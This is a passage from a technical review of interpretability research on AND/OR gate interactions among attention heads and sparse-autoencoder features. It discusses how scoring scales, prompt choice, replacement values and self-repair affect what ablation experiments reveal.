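Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 572 training configurations to find out which parts of JuntaLearner matter. For all three scores and all three models, starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better predicted scores than using single heads throughout training. They call this the clearest sign that sets matter, but each of the nine estimated differences is smaller than its standard deviation.

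The evidence for witnesses is weaker. Holding all eligible heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved net removal by an estimated 0.7 standard deviations but lowered removal by 1.8 and faithfulness by 2.5. However, on all five Qwen3 tasks, the best configuration for net removal used witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions, but they didn't test this.

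None of the three default configurations uses witnesses, so the default's results in the table come entirely from patching sets. Witnesses solve preemption in the IOI example, but they have not yet produced a generally better ranking.

JuntaLearner also doesn't label gates. A head can rank highly because it belongs to an AND gate, because it belongs to an OR gate whose other members were in the same sets, or because it contributes independently. In a search for gates, JuntaLearner is mainly useful for producing a shortlist, and unlike conditional co-ablation, it doesn't need known heads to start from. Measuring every pairwise interaction among the top 25 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take 326 runs per prompt pair: one intact run, 25 single ablations and 300 joint ablations. Testing every pair in the model would take more than half a million runs.

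## AND and OR relations among sparse features

Heads and MLP layers are fixed parts of a model, but features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations. An AND or OR gate between two features can therefore reflect how the model computes or only how the autoencoder divided up an activation.

### What changes when the units are features

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used autoencoders for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features per layer, which makes about 600 million pairs between one layer and the next. But only a few dozen features are usually active at any token, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing because its strength is already zero. If 64 features are active, they form 2,016 pairs. It is harder to find text in which a particular pair is active together. After 10 million tokens,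 86 percent of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 had fired together ten times or fewer.

Sparsity also makes "OR" ambiguous. Suppose a later feature D fires whenever A or B does:

| Active on this input | D without A | D without B | D without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Off | On | Off | 0 |
| A and B | On | On | Off | +1 |

Suppose feature D is the logical OR of features A and B across the dataset. Ablation can reveal the OR gate only on inputs where both A and B are active, so if they rarely overlap, their interaction is zero on almost every input. This problem doesn't arise when D is the AND of A and B, because both are active whenever D is.

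A single feature may also contain a conjunction. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe an autoencoder that has several narrow colour features instead of a general one. Each fires when colour comes up in a particular context, such as gendered language. This conjunction of colour and context is part of the feature's firing condition, so ablating pairs of features can't reveal it.

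### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Balcells and colleagues made an early attempt to find gates among features, using counts of which features fire together. They treated a feature as active when it reached 20 percent of its maximum strength, and scored each pair of features A and D in neighbouring layers in two ways:

- **Necessity:** of the tokens where D is active, the share where A was active one layer earlier.
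- **Sufficiency:** of the tokens where A is active, the share where D is active one layer later.

A later feature was a candidate AND gate if a few earlier features had necessity scores very close to 1, and a candidate OR gate if a few had sufficiency scores that high. These examples each have exactly two earlier features, with scores of at least 0.999:

| Candidate | Earlier features | Later feature |
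|---|---|---|
| AND | Baltic countries; place names, especially Estonia | Estonia |
| AND | Sheep; the word "Lamb" | Lamb |
| OR | Organisations with "Life" in their names; terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life" | The term "Life" |
| OR | Current status; current states or occurrences | The word "currently" |

Each score tests only half of the gate's definition. High necessity means that D rarely fires without both A and B, but an AND gate also requires D to fire whenever both do. If A is an earlier copy of D and B is a broader feature, both necessity scores will be high even though D needs only A. This could be true of the Estonia example, since one of its inputs already responds to Estonia. For an OR gate, high sufficiency doesn't show that D fires *only* when A or B does. The same data could be used to test the other half of each definition.

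Even a complete set of counts would be weaker evidence than an ablation. Two features can fire together because both respond to the word "lamb", without either affecting the other. And if A and B always fire together, the counts can't show whether D needs both, either or neither. An ablation can turn off A while leaving B on, which shows whether D still fires without A.

Balcells and colleagues call their graph of features primarily correlational and checked it by zeroing earlier features one at a time. Higher-scoring pairs tended to have larger causal effects, but the relationship was weak. They avoided ablating two features at once because the two might interfere with each other, but measuring that interaction would have tested their gates. As they acknowledge, the check can miss redundant features, so it is least reliable for OR gates.

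### How much do features interact?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure interactions between features by removing them in groups. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features at one layer and token, remove random subsets of them, and record the effect on the model's output. They keep the rest of the activation fixed, including the autoencoder's error. Like heads in the same layer, these features can't form a chain, so any AND-like result comes from converging inputs.

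They then fit an additive model, which predicts each score from a constant plus one effect per feature. Their additivity residual is the share of the variation that the best such model leaves unexplained:

SAR₁ = unexplained variance / total variance across subsets

SAR₂ is the same quantity after adding a term for every pair. For two features, with all four subsets equally likely, SAR₁ takes these values:

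| Relation | Both kept | Only A kept | Only B kept | Neither kept | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| AND gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| OR gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Exactly one must be active | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

AND and OR gates get the same value because the residual depends on the squares of the interactions, which drop their signs. The fitted pairwise model has a signed coefficient for each pair, so the same data could distinguish the two gates.

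Ma and colleagues tested three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six behaviours: copying a name, subject-verb agreement, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling facts, IOI and comparing numbers. Across these 18 settings, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so additive models explained roughly 92 to 98 percent of the variation. Adding pair terms still helped in every setting, and raised the average rank fidelity (the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on new subsets) from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pair terms with the same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms gave worse predictions, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more coefficients.

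A group of features with low residuals can still contain a strong gate. Suppose two of the 16 features form a full AND gate worth 1 point, and the other 14 contribute 0.5 points each. The gate's interaction makes up about 6 percent of the total variation, which is within the range that Ma and colleagues measured. Their results show that most variation in these groups is additive, but they don't show that every pair of features combines additively.

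The median residual also depends on the layer. On IOI in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.127 at layer 8 to 0.015 at layer 24, the layer used in the main comparison. Features near the end of a model have fewer layers left in which to interact, and the model may already have combined much of the information. Randomly chosen directions showed a similar decline with depth in most comparisons, so the features themselves don't explain all of the decline.

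As a control, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 features' contributions into new directions that covered the same part of the activation and had the same total. The rotated units interacted more than the learned features in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.120 with the rotated units and 0.022 with the learned features. The model and activation were the same in both cases, so the amount of interaction depends partly on which units a researcher chooses.

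Pair terms produced a much larger gain in a separate test. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers add such directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The team scored each combination by its accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Pair terms raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779 overall. Fidelity rose from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry, but fell from 0.506 to 0.416 in law and by smaller amounts in three other subjects.

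This is good evidence that researchers can't choose combinations of steering directions by adding up their separate effects. It's weaker evidence for AND and OR gates, because scoring by accuracy can make additive effects look like interactions, as in *ProxySPEX*, and because the test adds directions to the model instead of removing features the model was already using.

### Subadditive damage in a biology model

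The most detailed joint ablations of named features come from Geneformer, a transformer whose input is a cell represented as a sequence of genes rather than text. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined eight groups of three features, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven groups shared a biological process, such as cell division, and the eighth combined two processes. Kendiukhov ablated every combination within each group in 200 cells and measured the effects on features at layer 17.

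The main result is that the size of the joint effect, divided by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects, averaged about 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for triples. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1 percent were subadditive (smaller than the sum), 5.8 percent were additive and 0.14 percent were superadditive. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant and has no gates that need several of these features at once.

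The ablation results don't support this conclusion if "redundant" means that one feature can replace another. An OR gate would give a ratio above 1, whereas subadditive damage is AND-like. A three-way AND gate with equal separate effects would have a ratio of 1/3, because any one ablation does all the damage. The near absence of superadditive effects is therefore evidence against OR gates, but AND gates remain possible.

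Dependence in series is a more likely explanation. The three features come from successively later layers and usually concern the same process, so they may form a chain. Kendiukhov also found that a third feature added very little once the other two were gone, with median effects between 0.006 and 0.184. In an OR gate, the last remaining feature should matter most.

The ratio may also exaggerate how often effects are subadditive, because it ignores their direction. Suppose one ablation raises a target feature by 0.8 and another lowers it by 0.3. If the effects add exactly, the joint effect is 0.5, but the ratio is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45, which looks strongly subadditive. Signed interactions would avoid this problem. To test for a chain, a researcher could ablate the layer 0 feature while holding the other two at their normal strengths. If the effect disappears, the layer 0 feature acts through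 the other two.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) uses "redundancy" for the opposite pattern. It describes a language model with a layer of units built to perform logical operations. Ablating one of these units changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats (a measure of information), but ablating a block of them did more damage than the sum of the separate ablations, which is an OR-like pattern. Removing the direction that many of the units share had 148 times the effect of removing a random direction of the same size. The information is spread over many units, so the shared direction is a better target for ablation than any single unit.

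Joint tests of autoencoder features in language models are less informative. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that suppressing any two of three features spoiled a model's explanation of an engine. Suppressing any one of them at twice the strength also spoiled it, so the total amount of suppression alone could explain the pair results.

### How splitting a feature creates a gate

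An autoencoder can turn one signal into a gate by dividing it between two features. Suppose a direction in the residual stream has strength 2, and a later unit responds to that total strength. If one feature represents the whole signal, there is only one component to ablate. If two features each represent half, the result depends on the unit:

| What the later unit computes | Both halves | One half removed | Both removed | Apparent relation |
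|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, total) | 1 | 1 | 0 | OR gate |
| ReLU(total − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | AND gate |
| total/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Additive |

The model is the same whether the autoencoder learns one feature or two. In the first two rows, the later unit is nonlinear, but it has one input signal rather than two separate pieces of information to combine.

Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern, feature sharding, in which two features write nearly the same direction to the residual stream but fire in different contexts. In Pythia-160M, they found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "their" and "whose". In their sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. To test whether the two features have the same effect, Zhang and Wang added each direction at places where neither feature was active. The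 average logit of the word "aim" rose by 0.56 with one and 0.61 with the other, and the logit changes overall were very similar.

Counts of co-activation could make shards look like the inputs to an OR gate, because a later feature that responds to their shared direction will fire when either one is active. Ablation gives a different result. Only one shard is active on most inputs, so ablating it does damage while ablating the other appears to have no effect. Averaged over a dataset, the damage from ablating both shards is the sum of the damage from ablating each alone.

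Shards also differ from features related by absorption, where a general feature fails to fire in some specific cases because a more specialised feature fires instead. Zhang and Wang examined feature pairs that write similar directions and found that 21.5 percent fired at mostly separate positions, as shards do. In another 15.3 percent, one feature fired mostly within the other's range, which is compatible with absorption.

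Near-duplicates are especially common among the features that contribute most to an activation. In the median autoencoder, features in the top quarter by contribution had, on average, 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as active features overall. Experiments that select the most active features, like Ma and colleagues', may therefore include many near-duplicates. Before interpreting an interaction between features, researchers should compare the directions the features write and check how often the features fire together.

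### Features that cancel each other

Splitting can also produce features whose unwanted parts cancel when the features are added together. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to unusually large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. In the middle layers of the models they studied, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. Many autoencoders reconstruct that direction from several features that each point only partly along it.

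In a simplified case, feature A writes **p** + **u** and feature B writes **p** − **u**, where **p** lies along the dominant direction and **u** does not. Together they write 2**p**. Ablating A leaves **p** − **u**, so the model loses half of the dominant signal and gains a −**u** component that was not in the original activation. Ablating both removes the whole dominant signal but leaves no **u** component. Unless losing the whole dominant signal is very harmful, ablating both does less damage than the sum of the damages from ablating each alone, and the pair looks like an AND gate.

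Delisle and Tan found that when features are ablated one at a time, their stray parts, which lie outside the dominant direction, cause most of the damage. Removing only the stray part of a feature reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage in four models. These features also dominate importance rankings and vary between training runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

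A gate that appears in only one autoencoder is probably not a property of the model, so it is useful to train a second one and check. Delisle and Tan also give two remedies. In affected models, removing the dominant direction before training raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. For an existing autoencoder, excluding features that partly align with that direction from the ranking had a similar effect.

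### Inputs hidden in the reconstruction error

An OR gate can have a feature as one input and take its other input from the error term, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Ablating the feature alone then does no damage, and ablating other features with it doesn't reveal the gate, because the error term still carries the second input. To look for such a gate, a researcher has to treat the error term as another component and ablate it together with the feature.

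A high reconstruction score is only weak evidence that an autoencoder's error contains no backup features. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Balcells and colleagues searched the error for features that seemed to vanish between one layer and the next, and found no evidence of them there. This makes it less likely that features commonly move into the error between layers, but it doesn't rule out backups in the error.

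### Building interactions into the autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder adds its features together, so it needs a separate feature for any concept that isn't the sum of simpler ones. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for pairs and triples. Leaving out the triples, the reconstruction is

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ fᵢ**v**ᵢ + Σ fᵢfⱼ**w**ᵢⱼ

The vector **w**ᵢⱼ contributes only when features i and j are both active. In one example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature combine to represent Starbucks.

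Product terms make some conjunctions explicit. Suppose the features "star" and "coffee" each add 0.2 to a score, and their product adds 0.6. Removing either feature also removes the product, so it lowers the score by 0.8, while removing both lowers it by 1. The interaction is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is AND-like. If the product lowered the score instead, the interaction would be positive.

But the product describes what the activation contains, which the rest of the model may not use. The interactions seem to capture more than which features fire together. Across pairs in GPT-2 small, interaction strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features fired together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between ordinary features. Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how well 70,000 of the stronger pairs matched a combined concept, and 12 percent scored above 0.9.

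They also steered GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts, and their features outperformed ordinary ones on 21. However, they steered by adding the two features' separate directions, without the product term, so the result suggests that the individual features are useful but doesn't show whether the model uses their interaction. Researchers could test that by removing only the product term while keeping both features active.

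A language model may not learn to use logic built into it. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, about 48 percent of the logic units learned to combine two inputs on a parity task, which requires such combinations. But during language training, the signal of such combinations in the first layer steadily weakened.

### Reading gates from sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoid autoencoders by training language models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, so researchers can read how its inputs combine. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

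One circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, using just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to decide where to attend and the second to decide what to copy. This looks like an AND gate, but the weights show only where the two signals meet, not how strictly the head requires both. Without the first signal, the head might spread its attention over the whole text and still pick up a weak trace of the quotation mark's type. Ablating the two neurons separately and together would show how much the effect of each depends on the other.

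Gao and colleagues instead tested each circuit as a whole. Keeping only the circuit preserved task performance, and ablating only the circuit severely reduced it. The second result is evidence against a complete backup elsewhere in the model, but it can't rule out redundant components inside the circuit. When they simplified the circuit that counts nested brackets, they merged several components that seemed redundant. They warn that merging can hide different functions in what looks like one component. It also removes from the diagram the duplicates that a search for OR gates would need to test.

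Gates are easiest to read directly in weight-sparse models, but these models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They have also had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have trained sparse models to imitate the internal activations of ordinary ones, which could make gates in existing models easier to read, but those results are preliminary.

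## Telling a real gate from an effect of the intervention

In most models, researchers can't read a gate from the weights and have to infer it from the effects of ablations. Those effects depend on the model but also on the score, the prompts and the replacement values, and a poor choice of any of these three can make additive components look like a gate or hide a gate that exists. Self-repair is also hard to interpret, because it may be redundancy that the model learned or a side effect of the ablation.

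### The scale of the score

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and two heads each add 4 to the logit difference. Ablating one head lowers the difference by 4 and ablating both lowers it by 8, so the interaction is zero wherever the difference starts. If a researcher scores the probability of the right answer instead, the same two heads give these results:

| Intact logit difference | Damage from either head alone | Joint damage | Interaction | Apparent relation |
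|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.117 | 0.878 | +0.64 | Mostly OR |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.964 | 0 | Additive |
| 0 | 0.482 | 0.500 | −0.46 | Almost a full AND |

Probability barely changes with the logits when it is close to 1 or 0. In the first row, the probability starts so close to 1 that ablating one head barely lowers it. In the last row, ablating one head lowers the probability to about 0.02, so ablating the second can lower it by only about 0.02 more. If the intact model gives the right answer a probability near zero, even the joint ablation looks harmless, whatever the heads do.

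Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't solve the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that log probability stops rising once the right answer is the model's top guess. In the first row of the table, ablating either head alone would lower the log probability by 0.12, and ablating both would lower it by 2.12, which is still strongly OR-like. The *difference* between the two answers' log probabilities is safe because it equals the logit difference. Accuracy is the worst choice here because the model answers correctly after either single ablation and incorrectly after both, exactly as with a full OR gate.

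The scale also affects results in real models. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts. The last token of the fact's subject stood out much more when they scored patches by probability (a ratio of 4.33) than by logit difference (1.22). They also argue that scoring by probability can miss components that hurt performance, because a probability already near zero in the corrupted run has little room to fall when a patch restores such a component.

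Logit difference can also mislead, because it rises both when the right answer's logit rises and when the wrong answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model can raise the logit difference. In a denoising experiment, this looks like a component restoring the behaviour, which is the sign of an OR gate. Recording the two logits separately reveals the mistake.

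A full gate is still a full gate on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. In a full OR gate, the intact run and both single ablations give equal scores, and equal scores stay equal after rescaling. The same is true of the three ablated runs in a full AND gate. Partial gates can appear or disappear when the scale changes, and nearly all the interactions that researchers have measured are partial. A partial interaction that appears in probability but not in logit difference is most likely an effect of the scale.

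### Averages over prompts

Damage averaged over prompts can look additive even when it isn't additive on any single prompt. In the table below, three pairs of heads that behave quite differently have the same average damage, 0.5 from each head alone and 1 from both together.

| On individual prompts | Damage from A alone | Damage from B alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate on half the prompts, OR gate on the rest | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | −1 or +1 |
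| A does the whole job on half the prompts, B on the rest | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| A and B each do half the job on every prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction only adds and subtracts the four scores, so averaging it across prompts gives the same result as computing it from the average scores. Gates of opposite sign can cancel out in the average, but the average can't be positive unless at least one prompt has a positive interaction. This is no longer guaranteed if the researcher averages the sizes of the effects or divides one average by another.

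The remedy is to compute the interaction for each prompt and plot the distribution. One cluster on each side of zero would point to the first row of the table, and a single cluster at zero would point to the second or third. The damage from intervening on each component alone then distinguishes those two.

Results on ordinary text suggest that such variation is common. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in Pythia-410M and plotted the results for 5,000 tokens. On average, the model seemed to partly compensate for the loss of two of the heads, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For another head, 20.14, the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit had no clear relation to how much that logit changed when they ablated the head.

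Results on a single prompt vary with the choice of replacement activations. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the results differed substantially. A researcher who uses one replacement per prompt may mistake this variation for a mixture of gates. Repeating each prompt's four runs with several replacements shows how much of the variation comes from the prompt.

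### How far apart the two prompts are

A gate can also disappear because the corrupted prompt is too similar to the clean one. The bound described earlier, in which the interaction depends on two distances and a curvature, comes from an exact formula that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove for smooth functions. With the sign that applies to damage, it is

I = −**δ**ₕ · **H** · **δ**ᵣ

Here **δ**ₕ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and **δ**ᵣ is the change in the rest of the residual stream. **H** is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how much the score's sensitivity to one direction changes as the stream moves along another. If the later layers respond linearly, **H** is zero and there is no interaction.

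A simple case shows how quickly the interaction shrinks. Let the score be the product x × y, where both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt. Setting either to zero destroys the score, so this is an AND gate. Now suppose the corrupted prompt lowers each input only by d:

| d | Damage from changing one input | Interaction | Interaction as a share of a full AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
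| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 10% |

The single damages fall in proportion to d, but the interaction falls in proportion to d², so an AND gate looks almost additive when the prompts are nearly identical. The interactions of six IOI heads grew roughly in proportion to the distance patched. That is consistent with the square law, because the experiment varied only the head's output gradually and kept the change in the rest of the stream the same.

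The formula helps explain why noising and denoising rankings agree much better on some tasks than on others. The rank correlations given earlier fall from 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where one word changes, to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium with ABC prompts and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. The formula also explains an older assumption that there is no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Vig and colleagues, who brought causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020, found the two kinds of effect nearly equal across attention heads and built their framework on this assumption. Vig and colleagues used prompts that differed by a single pronoun. However, a small change in wording doesn't guarantee agreement. On the gender-bias task in the newer comparison, where the prompts also differ by one word, the rank correlation was only 0.603.

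Compiled toy models fail for the other reason, a lack of curvature. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs, every interaction was close to zero. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. The interaction can be nonzero only when a later step combines the patched variable with something else that the corrupted prompt also changes, such as when it compares two counts. If the prompt changes only one of the counts, the measured interaction is zero even though the program combines them.

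A near-zero interaction is therefore weak evidence against a gate unless the prompts change both inputs a lot. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when searching for components and wide ones when confirming a circuit. They also suggest corrupting one piece of information at a time. In their "Nobel Peace Prize" example, one set of corrupted prompts would replace only "Nobel" and another only "Peace". If the model needs both words, replacing either one should reduce performance as much as replacing both.

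### What takes the component's place

Khemais gives a simple reason why patching and ablation can disagree about the same component, even when the model contains no gate. In an additive model, patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts. Zero ablation changes it by the size of the contribution on the current prompt. Neither quantity limits the other:

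| Contribution on clean prompt | Contribution on corrupted prompt | Damage from noising | Damage from zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The last component contributes nothing in the intact model, but noising makes it look important because the patch adds a harmful signal. Patching the first component has no effect, so someone comparing a noising result with a zero-ablation result could mistake that component for one input of an OR gate.

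The disagreement comes from the replacement value. Some ablations edit the model's weights while patching overwrites its activations, but Khemais shows that this difference doesn't matter for a single component. Removing a direction from the component's output weights gives every later part of the network exactly the same inputs as removing that direction from its activations.

When the later computation has a threshold, which gate appears can also depend on the replacement value. In the toy OR gate min(1, x + y) with both heads at 1, zeroing one head leaves the output at 1 and zeroing both gives 0, so the gate is visible. But if each head's average output is 0.5, mean-ablating one or both leaves the output at 1, so the heads appear to have no effect.

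In their search for the IOI backup heads, Gong and colleagues tried replacing head activations with zeros, the average activation over 96 IOI prompts, one activation drawn at random from those prompts, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread as the real activations. For the two random replacements, they drew one replacement per head and used it in both the intact model and the model without name-movers. The table gives the AUC for each ranking.

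| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth once the name-movers are gone | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

Growth recovers the backups well with all four replacements, so this result doesn't depend on the artificial value of zero, which gives the lowest scores in both rows. But AUC only compares positions in a ranking, so it doesn't show that a given pair of heads has the same interaction, or even one of the same sign, under each replacement. The Greater-Than experiment tested this more directly for one pair, and found that the interaction between MLP 1 and MLP 2 was nearly the same with mean ablation and resampling.

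Zero ablation tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so normalisation amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2 percent of tokens where it contributed most to the right answer. The normalisation scale shrank on 90.66 percent of those tokens with resampling, 98.75 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zeroing sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been supporting it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

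Normalisation also means that ablating a head changes the output of the MLP in the same layer, which reads the stream after the head has written to it. Khemais derives this interaction exactly. Its main term grows in proportion to the output removed, and the rest grows at most with the square of that output. In 39 ablation set-ups on small transformers trained on a synthetic task, the additive model predicted the ablated network less well when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. We have no threshold below which a researcher can safely treat a head and its MLP as independent. The first 14 set-ups suggested one, but it disappeared when Khemais tested 25 more.

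### How models compensate for an ablation

Self-repair is harder to deal with than these distortions because no choice of score or prompt removes it. Rushing and Nanda measure it by comparing two changes:

self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A study that used this measure on general text found that later parts of the model partly compensate for the loss of a single head, for many heads and across several model families. Earlier work had covered only narrow tasks or the removal of whole layers.

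The compensation has at least three sources. Another component may contribute more, a component that was opposing the answer may oppose it less, or normalisation may amplify what is left. McGrath and colleagues saw the first two in their Chinchilla model, where typically only one later attention layer increased its contribution. When they ablated earlier layers, attention made up a large part of the response, but when they ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less. For layer 23, the ablated layer's contribution explained 92 percent of the variation in compensation.

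Only the first source resembles an OR gate, but the interaction can't tell it from the second. Suppose component A adds 1 to the score. In one model, B is idle and restores 0.7 if A is lost. In another, B normally cancels 0.7 of what A writes and does nothing when A is absent:

| Role of B | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | +0.7 |
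| Canceller | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.7 |

The self-repair and the interaction are both 0.7 in each model. The separate damages distinguish the models, as they did for the blocking relation described earlier. Denoising or measuring direct effects can then confirm which one is present.

Rushing and Nanda traced much of the cancelling to a few neurons. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. The neurons involved change with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 percent of tokens, so a head and a neuron could interact strongly on some prompts but have almost no interaction on average. Many other neurons change slightly in both directions, so the few strongest don't account for all of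 the cancelling.

The share of self-repair due to normalisation is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda's summary gives it as about 30 percent, but their analysis calculates that figure as a share of the head's direct effect, after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent. If a model restores half of a head's direct effect, then 30 percent of the direct effect is 60 percent of the repair. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists and warn against reading it as a precise estimate.

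### Learned redundancy or a by-product?

No attention head is removed from a language model in ordinary use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favor models that still work without it. Nobody has tested this directly.

Rushing and Nanda lean towards the view that later heads compensate for an ablated head as a by-product of the model's normal computation, so no head needs to have learned to respond to damage. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer works to improve it. Several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job.

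Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence fits iterative inference well. When they tripled a GPT-2 medium head's output and added it to the residual stream that the head reads, the head contributed less to the answer. When they gave the IOI backup heads the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, the backup heads began moving names too. But other heads don't seem to back up previous-token and induction heads in this way, though Rushing and Nanda describe this impression as anecdotal. Iterative inference can therefore explain only part of what a model does.

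Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the layer just before it wrote. They also varied how much of the earlier layer's output the next layer received. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output, most clearly in early layers. An experimenter who saw only the effect of removal might mistake the next layer for a backup, when it usually corrects the earlier layer.

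This can't explain the IOI backups, however, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that the response to removal may come from a separate self-repair mechanism, since removing a layer puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

For the IOI backups, two freezing experiments allow a more direct test. In the first, described earlier, Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scales at their intact values, and the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth. If rescaling had created that growth, the backups should also have become harder to find. Instead, the AUC for finding them rose from 0.941 to 0.983, because unrelated heads lost more of their growth. The second experiment also fixed the average that normalisation subtracts, and the AUC was 0.978. Rescaling therefore inflates the backups' growth but is not its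 main cause.

The second experiment removed the name-movers and stopped chosen heads from responding, by holding them at their intact outputs. As described earlier, freezing the eight labelled backups cost a further 0.57 of logit difference. The same test on other sets of eight heads gives that number some context:

| Heads held at their intact outputs | Further loss | Labelled backups in the set |
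|---|---|---|
| The 8 labelled backups | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 8 |
| Top 8 by growth | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 4 |
| Top 8 by a gradient score from the intact model | 1.36 ± 0.03 | 0 |
| Top 8 by correlation with the name-movers' output | 1.97 ± 0.06 | 3 |
| 8 random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 0.25 on average |

The loss shows that the backups do respond and that their response supports the behaviour. But the effect isn't specific to them, because freezing a set with no labelled backups caused more than twice the loss. Freezing also stops harmful heads from becoming less harmful, so a large loss can come from cancellers as well as backups. And the random sets varied so much that some may have caused as much loss as the labelled heads. Freezing each head separately and recording whether it helps or hurts in the intact model would show which kind of compensation is occurring.

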